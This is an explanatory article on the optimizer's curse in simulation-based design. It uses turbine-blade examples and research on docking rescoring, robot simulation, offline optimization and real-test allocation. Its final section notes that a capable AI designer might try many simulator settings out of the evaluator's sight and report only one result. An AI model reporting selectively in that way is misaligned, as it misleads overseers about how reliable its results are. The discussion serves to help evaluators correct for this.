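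If the team knew how common and how large the fixed fault was, it could calculate the expected true performance at each score. The expected performance rises to 114.4 at a score of about 130, then drops to about 100 at a score of 140, because a blade that scores 140 has a 99% chance of being an artifact. After a search of a million blades, the team should therefore reject the winner and build a blade that scores about 130. The search would produce around 15 blades within a point of that score. Ordinary shrinkage would instead correct the winner's score from 151 to 125 and leave it in first place. Few teams know the size and frequency of a fault in advance, so a cruder method like picking across rank ranges is useful.

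### Rescoring the leaders with another method

A molecule that scores well only because of a flaw in one scoring method should get an unremarkable score from a method without that flaw. If two methods have unrelated flaws and each has artifacts at a rate of one in 100,000, only one molecule in 10 billion would be an artifact in both. The second method can be much slower than the first, because it has to score only the top-ranked molecules.

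*Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a post on the drug-discovery blog Practical Fragments, describes how Shoichet and collaborators tried this on the 1.7-billion-molecule search against AmpC. They used FACTS, a method that calculates the effect of the surrounding water differently, to rescore more than 1,400 molecules they had already tested. Most of the true inhibitors formed a cluster when the researchers plotted one score against the other. Of the 268 molecules outside the cluster, 262 had shown no activity even at a high concentration.

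The researchers then applied the filter to 128 untested high-scoring molecules. It flagged 39 as likely artifacts, and none of them worked. Of the other 89, 51 worked. Testing only those 89 would have raised the hit rate from 40% to 57% without losing any inhibitors. With only 39 flagged molecules, though, the true hit rate among molecules the filter flags could still be as high as about 7%.

A method that takes more computation is not always a better filter. On the same 128 molecules, a more computationally demanding water model called GBMV caught at most 24 of the 39 artifacts and wrongly flagged 9 molecules that worked. Free energy perturbation, which is also much slower than FACTS, caught 37 and flagged none that worked. FACTS made mistakes on other proteins. In searches against nine targets, it flagged between 7% and 19% of the leading molecules, and for each of three targets, the flagged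 molecules included one potent molecule.

Rescoring has been less successful at separating all the molecules that bind from all those that do not. In *On the Difficulty to Rescore Hits from Ultralarge Docking Screens*, Sindt, Bret and Rognan (2025) applied eight rescoring methods, ranging from simple formulas to machine learning and quantum mechanics, to lists of tested molecules from ten successful searches. The most sophisticated methods usually did best, but none could reliably tell binders from inactive molecules in every case. Adjusting each molecule's position before rescoring slightly improved the physics-based methods but made the simple formulas and machine-learning methods worse.

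These findings are compatible with the success of FACTS on AmpC, because Shoichet and collaborators used it for the easier task of finding only molecules on which two scores disagreed sharply, as a rare artifact should make them do. Of the 89 molecules that passed their filter, 38 still failed in the laboratory. Those failures are probably ordinary errors, which a second method may share or be too imprecise to detect.

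Newer AI models have not solved this problem. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) rescored tested molecules from three docking searches with AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2. Both models predict the structure of a protein and molecule together, and Boltz-2 also predicts how strongly they bind. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one, which would be 50% for guessing.

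| Protein | Molecules tested | Active | Docking | Boltz-2 | AlphaFold3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ2 receptor | 506 | 201 | 79% | 84% | 56% |
| AmpC | 1,293 | 247 | 77% | 68% | 61% |
| D4 receptor | 541 | 205 | 71% | 71% | 46% |

For AlphaFold3, Kim and colleagues used the model's confidence in each molecule's position as the score. The model's developers did not design this confidence to measure binding strength. Kim and colleagues think docking had an advantage because it had been used to choose most of the molecules, although the lists also included some with mediocre or poor docking scores.

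The AI models can have artifacts too. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered proteins to fill the binding pocket, and such models still placed molecules there with high confidence. A model with different flaws can still be useful as a second check. The AI scores were only weakly correlated with the docking scores, so Kim and colleagues suggest that combining the two may help teams decide which molecules to test.

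## Limiting the use of simulator error during the search

Rescoring the top designs can catch artifacts after a search has found them. A team can also change the search itself so that simulator error has less influence on which designs it generates. The team can average scores over many versions of the simulator, correct the objective with a formula, penalize designs with uncertain scores, or stop the search earlier. None of these methods works against every kind of error.

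### Averaging over many versions of the simulator

A simulator needs values for physical quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as friction. If the team fixes each one at its best guess, the search may favor a design that does well only at those values. Robotics researchers often use domain randomization instead. They draw the values at random many times and score each design by its average performance over the resulting versions of the simulator.

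Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, studied how optimistic such an average remains when it covers only n versions. Their candidates are policies, or control rules for a robot, and a policy's true performance is its average over all possible versions. They define

simulation optimization bias = average top score on n random versions − true performance of the best policy.

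This bias is never negative because, as Ben-Haim's proof shows, the top score is at least as high as that of the truly best policy, whose score is right on average. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. Hobbs and Hepenstal had proved a similar result for planning programs.

Adding a simulator version can't increase the bias. If the team has n + 1 versions, leaving out each one in turn gives n + 1 sets of n versions. A policy's average score over all the versions equals the average of its scores on these sets. Picking the top-scoring policy separately for each set gives an average score at least as high as picking one policy for all of them. The average top score therefore falls or stays the same as n grows, while the true performance of the best policy does not change.

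The definition compares the top score with the best policy, not the chosen one, so the average overstatement is the bias plus the average regret. Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person strapped into a catapult on either Mars or Venus, who must set the spring to fly as low as possible without knowing which planet it is. Venus has a probability of 70%, and the best setting gives an average height of 30.1 meters. If the person optimizes over 30 random draws of the planet, the bias is about 0.91 meters. The average regret is about the same, so the chosen setting's average height is 29.2 meters in the simulation but 31.0 meters in reality.

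Suppose the turbine team's blades will work at many sites, and a blade's true performance is its average over them. Each version of the simulator describes one site. Of the error variance of 25, 16 comes from the choice of site and 9 from missing physics that affects the scores at every site equally.

| Versions averaged | Average true performance of the best-scoring of 100 blades | Average overstatement |
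|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108.9 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 110.2 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 110.6 | 4.2 |
| Unlimited | 110.8 | 3.9 |

Averaging four versions removes most of the overstatement that averaging can remove. The last 3.9 points come from the missing physics, so adding more versions will not reduce them.

### SPOTA and two balancing robots

Muratore and colleagues turned this analysis into a training method called SPOTA, short for Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment. It decides how many versions are enough by checking how much a policy could gain from retraining on new ones:

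1. Draw several versions of the simulator, five in the first round, and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Train 20 reference policies, each starting from the candidate but using its own newly drawn versions (one each in the first round).
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on that reference's versions, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and record how much better the reference does.
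4. Resample these gaps 1,000 times to get an approximate 95% upper limit on the average gap. If the limit is no higher than a chosen threshold, keep the candidate. Otherwise, start again with more versions.

The reference policies have an advantage because they trained on the versions used for the comparison. The average gap is therefore the candidate's regret plus the simulation optimization bias on the reference's versions. If training always finds the best policy, this sum is at least as large as the candidate's own average overstatement, because each reference trains on fewer versions than the candidate. In practice, training doesn't always find the best policy, and some references did worse than the candidate on their own versions. When that happened, the program substituted a larger gap from another reference or, if it couldn't, counted the gap as zero. A weak training algorithm could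 make the gaps look small and stop the process too soon.

The researchers tested the method on a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its center and a cart that balances a pole. A policy earned at most one point per time step, over up to 2,000 steps for the ball and 2,500 for the pole. The thresholds were 50 points for the ball and 60 for the pole, and training stopped at limits of 46.42 and 55.14. The check takes a lot of computation, since only about a fifth of the simulated training is used to train the candidate.

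They then ran the policies on real machines without further training, with 40 trials per policy for the ball and 10 for the pole. Policies trained on a single version had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in every pole trial and all but two ball trials. Policies trained on randomized versions succeeded in most cases. This is good evidence for randomization but weak evidence for the stopping rule, because EPOpt, a randomized method without that rule, also usually succeeded.

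All the policies lost more performance on the real cart than on the real plate. Muratore and colleagues attribute this to effects missing from the simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. Randomizing the gear's radius does not simulate worn teeth. SPOTA's limit holds only if the real machine resembles one of the simulated versions the team might have drawn, and checking this requires real tests.

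### Correcting the objective with a formula

A team that optimizes over a sample of data or simulator versions can sometimes calculate directly how much the result overstates performance. In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) derive a correction for decisions that minimize an average loss over n data points. Each data point shifts the decision in a direction that lowers the loss at that point, and the same point is then used to evaluate the decision. The correction measures how far each point shifts the decision and how much that shift lowers the loss at that point.

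For one adjustable setting with no constraints,

average overstatement ≈ V / (n × C)

where V is the variance, across data points, of the slope of the cost at the best setting, and C is the average curvature of the cost there. In the catapult example, V/C is 54.5 meters, and dividing by 30 draws gives 1.8 meters, the same overstatement as before. The person could estimate V and C from the 30 draws without solving the problem again. For several settings, the formula uses matrices of slopes and curvatures, and a more flexible decision rule usually needs a larger correction.

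The criterion estimates how well a procedure's decisions would perform on average over many data sets of the same size. It does not reduce the chance variation in a single forecast, which is usually larger than the bias. It is mainly useful for comparing procedures, because the raw average favors whichever procedure fits the data most closely. In one portfolio problem, Iyengar and colleagues used it to choose a limit on the size of each investment. It found the best limit in 65% of 200 trials, compared with 6% for the raw average. Ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on nine tenths of the data and evaluates on the rest, found it in 63% but took about ten times as much computation.

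The formula requires a known cost function that is smooth almost everywhere, positive curvature at the optimum, and a search that gets very close to that optimum. It does not apply directly to linear programs, and it may be unreliable for large neural networks. It doesn't suit a choice from a list of 100 separate blades, because there is no slope to calculate. Most importantly for simulation, it corrects only for the limited sample and treats the cost function as exact, so if the simulator has the wrong physics, the corrected score will still include that error.

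### Penalizing uncertain designs

A lower confidence bound is a design's score minus a multiple of its error spread. Like shrinkage towards a common average, it changes the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others. The earlier turbine blades, for example, scored 118 and 114, with error spreads of 5 and 2.5. Subtracting two spreads gives 108 and 109, so the team picks the second blade, as it would after shrinkage. Subtracting only one gives 113 and 111.5, so the team picks the first.

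The penalty doesn't account for what the team knows about each family of designs. If the first blade came from the new family that averages 112, its true score would average 115, compared with 111.2 for the second. Subtracting two spreads from the raw scores would still lead the team to pick the second blade and lose 3.8 points on average. If the goal is high average performance, shrinkage works better than the penalty. A penalty makes more sense when a poor result would hurt much more than a good one would help, and the team should then apply it to the shrunken estimate.

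A surrogate rarely comes with a reliable estimate of its error spread. One substitute is to train several surrogates and penalize designs on which they disagree. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes MOReL and MOPO as early methods of this kind in reinforcement learning, and proposes doing without such penalties. Disagreement can reveal errors that differ between surrogates, but surrogates trained on the same incomplete data may all agree on a wrong prediction.

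### Conservative surrogates

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, instead built caution into the surrogate's training. They considered teams that have a fixed set of past results and can't run new tests. An ordinary surrogate can badly overrate designs unlike those in its data, and a search tends to find those designs. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) calls this objective hacking.

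During training, Trabucco and colleagues repeatedly ran a short search on the current surrogate, taking 50 uphill steps from designs in the data. They lowered the surrogate's predictions for the designs the search reached and raised them for the original designs, while still fitting the known results. They also limited the final search to 50 steps, to keep it in the region where they had lowered the predictions. The surrogate still overrates new designs if the adjustment is too weak, but the search stays at designs already in the data if it is too strong. They proved, under several simplifying assumptions, that a strong enough adjustment stops the surrogate from overrating, on average, the designs such a search finds.

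In their benchmark results, searching on the conservative surrogate produced a better design than the best one in the data on all seven tasks. In a task to design the body of an ant-like robot, the best design in the data scored 0.565 on a normalized scale of true performance, while an uphill search on an ordinary surrogate reached only 0.293. But in a task to find DNA sequences that bind to a protein, the ordinary surrogate led to a score of 0.977, compared with 0.945 for the conservative one. The robot has 60 adjustable dimensions, while there are only 65,536 DNA sequences of the required length of eight, so there were probably fewer sequences whose performance the ordinary surrogate could overestimate. Each method's score is for the best of the 128 designs it proposed, so these scores do not show how much the surrogate overestimated the design it ranked first.

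Recent evidence on caution is mixed. *Conservative quantum offline model-based optimization* (2025) added a similar penalty to a surrogate that runs on a quantum computer, and consistently got a better trade-off between usefulness and novelty in the designs. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on fixed data with varying degrees of caution, then let them adapt to a learned reward. More cautious initial training led to more damage from exploiting flaws in that reward. They recommend calibrating caution rather than maximizing it.

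Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, trained the surrogate to rank good designs above poor ones, because the search depends more on the right order than on accurate values. They did not add a conservative penalty. Their method reached 0.941 on the ant-like robot and 0.988 on the DNA task, and had the best average rank in a comparison with six other methods published since 2024. This approach aims to reduce regret but doesn't produce a forecast, because training on order alone leaves the scale of the predictions arbitrary.

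Ranking still requires relevant data. Lyu and colleagues derived an upper limit on ranking error that rises as good designs lie further from the data. In their test on a standard mathematical function, errors also rose with distance for all three training methods they compared, though the upper limit alone does not prove that the error must be large. For high-risk decisions, they suggest studying methods that can decline to choose.

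### Optimizing against bad cases

Robust methods choose the design that performs best under the worst conditions in some set. EPOpt, the rival method in the robot experiments, trains on the worst-performing fifth of its simulator versions. It performed somewhat worse under normal conditions but better in difficult ones, such as low friction. Distributionally robust optimization considers every probability distribution within a chosen distance of the observed data and picks the decision with the best worst-case average.

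The chosen distance determines how cautious the method is. Iyengar and colleagues tested a range of distances on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations. A small positive distance gave the best true performance, but a distance of zero, which means no caution, had the best raw average. Using their criterion led to the small positive distance. A team can therefore tune the distance, as long as it doesn't judge the results by the same inflated scores.

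Robust methods can discard good designs if they assess each one against its own worst case. Suppose one blade scores 118 in clean air and 108 in dusty air, while another scores 115 and 107. The ranges overlap, yet the first blade is better in both conditions. Gonzalez-Hodar, Milz and Song (2025), in *Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty*, avoid this problem by comparing designs in pairs under the same inputs. For each pair, they find the largest difference that any input distribution compatible with the data could produce. Their method returns the set of designs that might be the best, at a chosen confidence level. The method suits a team with one fixed batch of data, such as a single customer survey. It allows for errors in the estimated inputs and random variation between runs, but assumes the simulator would rank the designs correctly if its inputs were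 right.

### Stopping earlier

Searching less reduces the overstatement, but it usually reduces true performance too. In the turbine example, the best-scoring of 10 blades is overstated by 5.4 points, compared with 8.9 for the best of 100, but its true performance is also 3.5 points lower. Under the normal model, stopping early lowers true performance by t²/s² points for each point of overstatement it avoids. This loss is one point when t and s are equal, and four when the simulator's error spread is half the spread of true performance.

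The same trade-off holds in the step-by-step search through 100 yes-or-no choices. Halfway through, the blade's average score is 125 and its average real performance is 112.5, so the score overstates performance by 12.5 points. By the end, the overstatement has doubled to 25, but real performance has risen to 125. A team that stopped halfway to get a more accurate score would give up 12.5 points of real performance. It would do better to finish the search and correct the score for the expected overstatement.

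Stopping early makes sense if simulation is expensive. Going from 100 blades to 200 improves the chosen blade by about 0.8 points on average. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes ten times as many extra runs and adds about 0.7 points. The team should stop when the next batch costs more than the expected improvement is worth. It should calculate that improvement from the shrunken scores, because the raw scores would make it look twice as large.

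More search can also make the chosen design worse, for example when errors have heavy tails or the search moves into regions that the surrogate predicts badly. In the earlier example, where a fault adds 40 points to one blade in 100,000, the chosen blade's true performance peaks at about 112.5 when the team searches roughly 5,000 to 10,000 blades. The team can't find this peak from the scores, because they keep rising as the search grows.

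Accepting the first design that passes a threshold saves runs but does little to reduce the overstatement. With a threshold of 115, the turbine team needs 59 runs on average to find a blade, and that blade performs almost as well as the best of 100. But the scores of blades that pass this threshold overstate their performance by an average of 8.8 points, so the team should set its threshold using corrected scores. For example, if it wants an expected true performance of at least 108, it should wait for a raw score of 116.

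## Spending real tests on the leading designs

After correction, the turbine blade with the highest simulated score out of 100 has an expected true performance of 108.9, with a spread of about 3.5 points. Most teams can afford to build and test a few leading designs before committing to one. Good tests reduce the uncertainty in the forecast and often show that another blade is a better choice than the top scorer.

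### Combining a test with the corrected score

Suppose the team tests the winning blade. The test's errors average zero, have a spread of 2 points and are unrelated to the simulator's errors, and the result is 106. The team should weight each figure by one over its variance. The corrected score has a variance of 12.5 and a weight of 0.08, while the test has a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.25, so

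combined estimate = (0.08 × 108.9 + 0.25 × 106) / (0.08 + 0.25) = 106.7

with a spread of 1/√0.33, or 1.7 points.

After this result, the first blade's estimate is lower than the second's. The second-best of 100 blades typically scores 115.2, which shrinks to an estimate of 107.6. The team should therefore test the second blade next, or build it if no tests are left. The first blade would have kept the higher estimate only with a test result above 107.2.

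A common mistake is to combine the test result with the raw score. Here, weighting the raw score of 117.7 according to its error variance of 25 gives an estimate of 107.6, and this method overstates the winner by 1.2 points on average. Medical statisticians face the same problem in drop-the-loser trials, which compare several treatments and then test the best one on new patients. Bowden, Brannath and Glimm (2014), in *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean for two-stage drop-the-loser trials*, simulated such trials with six treatments. When true effects varied as much as the errors and both stages were equally precise, the plain average of the two stages was too high by 0.63 of its nominal standard error.

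In the same units, the typical error was 1.12 for the plain average, 1.21 for the best unbiased estimate, and 0.94 to 0.97 for estimates that used shrinkage. Using only the second stage would have given 1.41. Removing all the bias made the estimate less accurate because it discarded useful information from the first stage. Shrinkage could lose its advantage when one treatment was far better than five equal ones.

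The choice of method matters less when the test is much more accurate than the simulator. A blade team that doesn't trust its prior can report the test result alone, with a spread of 2 points instead of 1.7.

### Tests that share the simulator's errors

A test corrects the winner's score only to the extent that its errors are unrelated to those that helped the blade win. Suppose the team checks the winner with a second simulator whose errors have the same spread of 5 and a correlation of 0.6 with the first simulator's. The winner's first score is 8.9 points too high on average, so its second score will average 5.3 points too high, at about 114. This would seem to confirm that the blade is very good. If the team treats the two simulators' errors as independent, its combined estimate will average 110.6, still 1.8 points too high.

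Physical tests can share errors with a simulator too. If the simulator assumes clean air and the test rig supplies clean air, the team can't learn from the test that dust will damage the blade in service. The best check differs from the simulator in whatever the team thinks is most likely to be wrong. For example, Shoichet and collaborators rescored docked molecules with a different model of water.

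### How many leaders to test

The table shows what the team gains by testing more of its 100 blades once each, starting from the top of the ranking. In the middle column, the team builds the blade with the highest combined estimate, or an untested blade if its corrected score is higher. The right column shows the average overstatement if the team instead picks the blade with the highest test result and reports that result unchanged.

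| Blades tested | Average true performance of the chosen blade | Overstatement of the highest test result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 108.9 | – |
| 1 | 109.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 110.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 111.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 111.5 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 111.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 111.8 | 1.9 |

The truly best blade averages 112.5, so five tests remove about 60% of the regret and the next five remove much less. These figures assume normal errors. If rare artifacts might fill the top of the ranking, the team should test designs from several parts of the ranking.

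Picking the best of the retested blades brings back a smaller version of the optimizer's curse, because a lucky test helps a blade win. The combined estimate allows for this if the prior is right. To get a figure free of this bias without relying on a prior, a team can test its final choice again and report only the new result. Rejected blades are subject to the opposite error, so a blade that did badly in one test is probably somewhat better than its result. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* notes that ranking treatments and dropping the worst leads to underestimates for those dropped.

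The team also has to choose between testing more blades and testing each one more precisely. With 20 tests, the chosen blade would average 111.6 if the team tested 20 blades once, 111.8 if it tested ten blades twice and 111.4 if it tested five blades four times. Testing ten blades twice is therefore slightly better than the other two plans. This assumes that repeated tests have independent errors. A badly calibrated rig would repeat part of its error each time, which would favor testing more blades.

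Animal breeders make the same choice when they judge a sire by its offspring. *A Strategy To Exploit Surrogate Sire Technology in Livestock Breeding Programs* reports simulations in which a total of 14,000 offspring was best divided among 112 candidates, with 125 each. The best number of candidates was the same whether or not the genetic test used for the first screening was accurate.

In other cases, a team can find a good plan by simulating the whole process. For drug screening, *Optimal design for high-throughput screening via false discovery rate control* (2017) simulates both stages 100 times for each combination of first-stage repeats and compounds to retest that fits the budget. It then picks the combination with the highest average number of confirmed hits. A fixed rule such as "retest the top quarter" can be wasteful. *Optimal Decision Making in High-Throughput Virtual Screening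 Pipelines* (2021) compared jointly optimized cut-offs with keeping a fixed 25%, 50% or 75% of candidates at each of four stages. The optimized cut-offs found more of the RNA molecules being sought than any fixed share did.

Testing in rounds can also help. *Conditionally unbiased and near unbiased estimation of the selected treatment mean* (Bowden and Glimm, 2013) compared two ways of using 600 patients to choose among six treatments. The first gave 100 patients to each treatment and picked the one with the best results. The second gave 75 to each, kept the two with the best results, and gave each of those another 75. The second plan found the truly best treatment clearly more often, though a similar plan for three treatments gained little.

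### Testing during the search

So far the team has tested blades only after its search. Testing during the search can do more, because the results can influence which designs the search generates.

The earlier search through 100 yes-or-no choices left 50 of them unsettled, and its final blade scored 150 but was worth 125. Testing that blade would reveal the overstatement but wouldn't improve the blade. If the team instead built 52 blades that combined the 50 unsettled choices in a balanced pattern, and tested each once, every test would provide evidence about every choice. The team could then pick the better option about 96% of the time, and the resulting blade would be worth about 148. This is an ideal case, since each choice has a separate effect that adds to the others.

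The aircraft-wing searches in WingBench are a more realistic comparison. Yang and colleagues ran each method ten times at each of three loads. Each search could use up to 4,096 surrogate predictions and 32 runs of the slow airflow simulator. A slow run was valid only if the simulator returned a usable result at all three flight speeds tested.

The simplest method finished its surrogate search first, then ran the slow simulator on the 32 wings the surrogate rated best. A second method kept a fixed list of 64 wings and used each slow result to decide which to test next. Two other methods used the results to generate new wings. After each slow run, they refitted a model of the chance that a wing would return a valid result and a model of the surrogate's error. They then searched with the updated models, using 128 more surrogate predictions, and chose the next wing to run. One generated wings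 with CMA-ES, which samples around the best designs found so far. The other used differential evolution, which makes new designs by adding differences between existing ones. A fifth method, SMAC3, used only the slow simulator.

| Method | Valid slow runs, low load | Medium load | High load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's 32 favorites | 0% | 26% | 37% |
| Reordering a fixed list | 0% | 27% | 35% |
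| New wings from feedback, CMA-ES | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| New wings from feedback, differential evolution | 29% | 62% | 62% |
| Slow simulator only | 36% | 28% | 15% |

Reordering a fixed list did not help, probably because the wings on it had the same weaknesses. The surrogate was trained only on simulations that had worked, but it predicts a score for any wing. It therefore doesn't rank a wing lower when the slow simulator fails on it, and a search for high scores readily finds such wings.

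At medium load, all ten CMA-ES searches with feedback ended with a valid wing, and their lift-to-drag ratios averaged 33.0. Only four of the ten searches that tested the surrogate's top-ranked designs ended with a valid wing, and those four averaged 33.2. At high load, all ten searches with feedback succeeded, averaging 31.6, while five of the others succeeded, averaging 32.1. Feedback thus made success far more likely, but the average ratio among successful searches was slightly lower. Comparing only those averages would miss the difference in reliability.

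The CMA-ES searches with feedback took time to find good wings. After four slow runs at medium load, all of them had a valid wing, but these wings averaged only 28.7. By then the searches had used just 512 surrogate predictions, while the simplest method had used its full 4,096. The method of generating new wings also mattered. At low load, differential evolution found a valid wing in all ten searches and CMA-ES with feedback found one in six, but differential evolution's wings were worse at the other two loads.

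While searching, both feedback methods added a bonus for uncertainty, whereas a cautious team might penalize uncertainty in its final choice. The two policies are compatible because testing an uncertain design can provide information that guides the search, while building one only adds risk. Each method's final recommendation was the best wing that had already passed the slow simulator.

Yang and colleagues also gave the task to AI agents running on the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that could write their own analysis code. An agent left to choose its own approach found a valid wing in all 30 searches, with average ratios of 18.2, 33.0 and 30.2 for the best wings at the three loads. These results were similar to those of the strongest conventional methods, but the agent started with different information and the comparison did not match total computing time. In one search, an agent told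 to reflect on its results built an extra predictor that overrated three tested wings by about 12%, while the original surrogate was within 0.5% on the same wings. After four slow runs, neither instructions to reflect nor a planning procedure had consistently improved the results.

### Predicting failures and interpreting them

Models that predict which designs will fail could keep a team from wasting tests, but they can be less reliable on the designs that a search selects. Yang and colleagues trained three standard predictors on 4,544 earlier wing designs. On held-out designs from the same collection, the predictors ranked a failing wing as riskier than a successful one 65% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the 3,840 wings that the surrogate-based searches had tested, the figure ranged from 41% to 75%, depending on the predictor and the load. At low load, no predictor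 did better than 52%.

A team can check for this weakness before it searches by testing its predictor on extreme designs. This gives a better idea of how the predictor will do in a search than testing on a random sample. When Yang and colleagues trained the predictors on the most typical 85% of designs and tested them on the most extreme 15%, the predictors' accuracy fell to between 52% and 63%.

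A failed simulation doesn't prove that a wing is bad. Across all the searches, 4,009 of 6,629 requests to the slow simulator returned no score, often because the software could not build a mesh around the wing. Yang and colleagues ran the original meshing program on 1,913 wings that had failed at this stage. All but one failed again, so the failures did not come from how the benchmark ran the program. But with 129 mesh layers instead of 81, the program built acceptable meshes for 605 of them. Time limits caused 31% of the failures among the five conventional methods, and some of those wings might have passed on a faster computer.

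The slow simulator may also be inaccurate. When different searches tested the same wing at the same load, their results agreed on whether it was valid in 800 of 809 cases. This shows that the outcomes are repeatable, but not that they match real flight, and nobody built the wings to check. Choosing the best of 32 slow results can therefore favor wings whose performance the slow simulator overestimates. Measuring the overestimate would require a check with different errors, such as a wind-tunnel test.

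### A few real trials and many simulated ones

Sometimes a design's true performance is an average over many conditions, and the team can afford real trials in only a few of them. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim for this case. The team fixes one robot policy, simulates it in many randomly drawn conditions, and runs real trials in a random subset of them. Then

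estimate = average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials.

The second term corrects the simulator's average error for this particular policy. The estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is poor, but it is less precise. If real and simulated results have equal variance, their differences vary less than the real results only when the correlation between the two is above 0.5. Below that, the estimate would be less precise than one from the real trials alone, even with unlimited simulation.

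Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and places them at a target. They scored each trial from 0 for no grasp to 1 for full success. They evaluated two policies. The first had learned to move only a tomato, and the second was π0, a general-purpose policy that they had trained further on seven objects. Each estimate used 60 paired trials, plus 700 extra simulations for the first policy and 2,100 for the second.

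| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real results | Variance of real − simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, real trials averaged 0.246, while simulations of the same trials averaged 0.188. Adding this gap of 0.058 to the extra simulations' average of 0.174 gives a corrected estimate of about 0.23. In the last case, π0 nearly always succeeded on the real robot, and the simulator could not predict its few failures. More simulation helps only up to a point, because the 60 paired trials limit how precisely the team can estimate the correction. For π0 in four positions, the benefit levelled off after about 500 extra simulations.

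The extra simulations must also represent the conditions that matter. Badithela and colleagues had 120 real objects and took the extra simulated ones from public libraries. In simulation with four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 on the real objects and 0.772 on the library objects, which suggests that the library objects were harder. If so, the corrected estimate would be too low for the real objects.

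The team should choose its design first and then run new paired trials on it. If it measures the correction on random designs, it will learn the simulator's average error. That error is zero in the turbine example, so the correction would leave the winner's overstatement of 8.9 points in place. If the team uses the paired trials to choose the design, the winning estimate will tend to be too high. With differences as variable as those for the tomato policy, an estimate from 60 pairs has a standard error of about 0.03. If the team made such estimates for ten equally good policies and picked the highest, that estimate would be about 0.05 too high on average.

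### Extra simulator runs

When a simulator has random error, a team can also spend its budget on more runs of the leading designs. Statisticians have developed many methods for this, under the name ranking and selection. One of the best known, optimal computing budget allocation, gives more runs to designs that are noisy or close to the leader. The number of runs for each rival is proportional to

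(spread of its random error / gap to the leader)².

If two blades are equally noisy and trail the leader by 2 and 4 points, the closer one gets four times as many runs. The leader gets a large share too, because every comparison involves it. A related method in Nelson (2022), *Let's Do Ranking & Selection*, divides 500 runs among five ways of allocating resources in a project, giving 190 to the eventual winner and 20 to the option that looked weakest.

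Using the same random inputs for every design can save even more runs. Nelson's tutorial includes a queue with 100 possible service rates. Ten independent runs of each left 16 rates that could still be the best, and 100 runs of each left seven. Ten runs of each with shared random inputs left three.

These methods can follow any search that relied on noisy scores. *Using Ranking and Selection to "Clean Up" after Simulation Optimization* describes a procedure that uses the existing runs to eliminate clearly inferior designs, then simulates the rest further until it can select the best or nearly the best design with a chosen probability.

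That probability refers to the best average result in the simulator, not in reality. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) warns that standard procedures can miss their promised accuracy when the simulator's inputs come from limited data. *Selection of the Most Probable Best* (2022) proposes choosing the design most likely to be best across the plausible inputs. This accounts for uncertain inputs but not for physics the simulator leaves out. For the turbine team, even unlimited simulator runs of all 100 blades would improve the chosen blade by less than 1 point on average, while one real test of each of the top five would improve it by 2.2 points.

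### What to report

Suppose the turbine team also tests its second and third blades, finds both worse than the first, and decides to build the first. It should forecast a performance of 106.7, with a 95% range of about 103 to 110. If a customer needs a minimum figure, the team should quote 103.8, which the blade has a 95% chance of reaching if the team's assumptions are right.

The team should also report the raw score of 117.7, the number of blades it scored, the assumed error spreads and all three test results, including those for the rejected blades. It should say whether the search used earlier scores to propose new blades, because the correction to 108.9 assumes it did not. It should also say which tests influenced the choice and which assumptions the test rig shares with the simulator. If some simulations failed, the team should report how many and why, rather than average the rest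 without saying so.

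## What a stronger AI designer changes

A team can hand the whole search to an AI system that proposes designs, runs the simulator, reads the results and picks a winner. A more capable system can change the overstatement in four ways, and several of them may happen at once:

- It can score more candidates. In the turbine example, going from 100 blades to 10,000 raises the overstatement from 8.9 points to 13.6.
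- It can make better use of each score. In the example with 100 yes-or-no choices, a search that built on its earlier scores reached an overstatement of 25 points in only 101 runs.
- It can propose candidates that are all good. They then differ little in real quality, so simulator error largely decides which one wins.
- It can do part of its search where the evaluator does not see it, for example by trying many simulator settings and reporting the result from only one.

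All of this can happen without any intent to deceive, so even an evaluator who is sure the system is honest has to correct the winning score.

### When every candidate is good

Suppose a stronger designer's blades have an average true performance of 110 instead of 100, with a standard deviation of only 1 point instead of 5. The blades still differ in shape, so the simulator's errors still have a standard deviation of 5. The best-scoring of 100 blades then scores 12.8 points above the average blade, but its true performance is only 0.5 points higher.

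| Batch | Average top score | Average true performance of that blade | Average overstatement | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original designer, 100 blades | 117.7 | 108.9 | 8.9 | 3.7 |
| Stronger designer, 100 blades | 122.8 | 110.5 | 12.3 | 2.0 |
| Stronger designer, 10,000 blades | 129.6 | 110.8 | 18.9 | 3.1 |
| Stronger designer, 100 blades, error spread of 1 | 113.5 | 111.8 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

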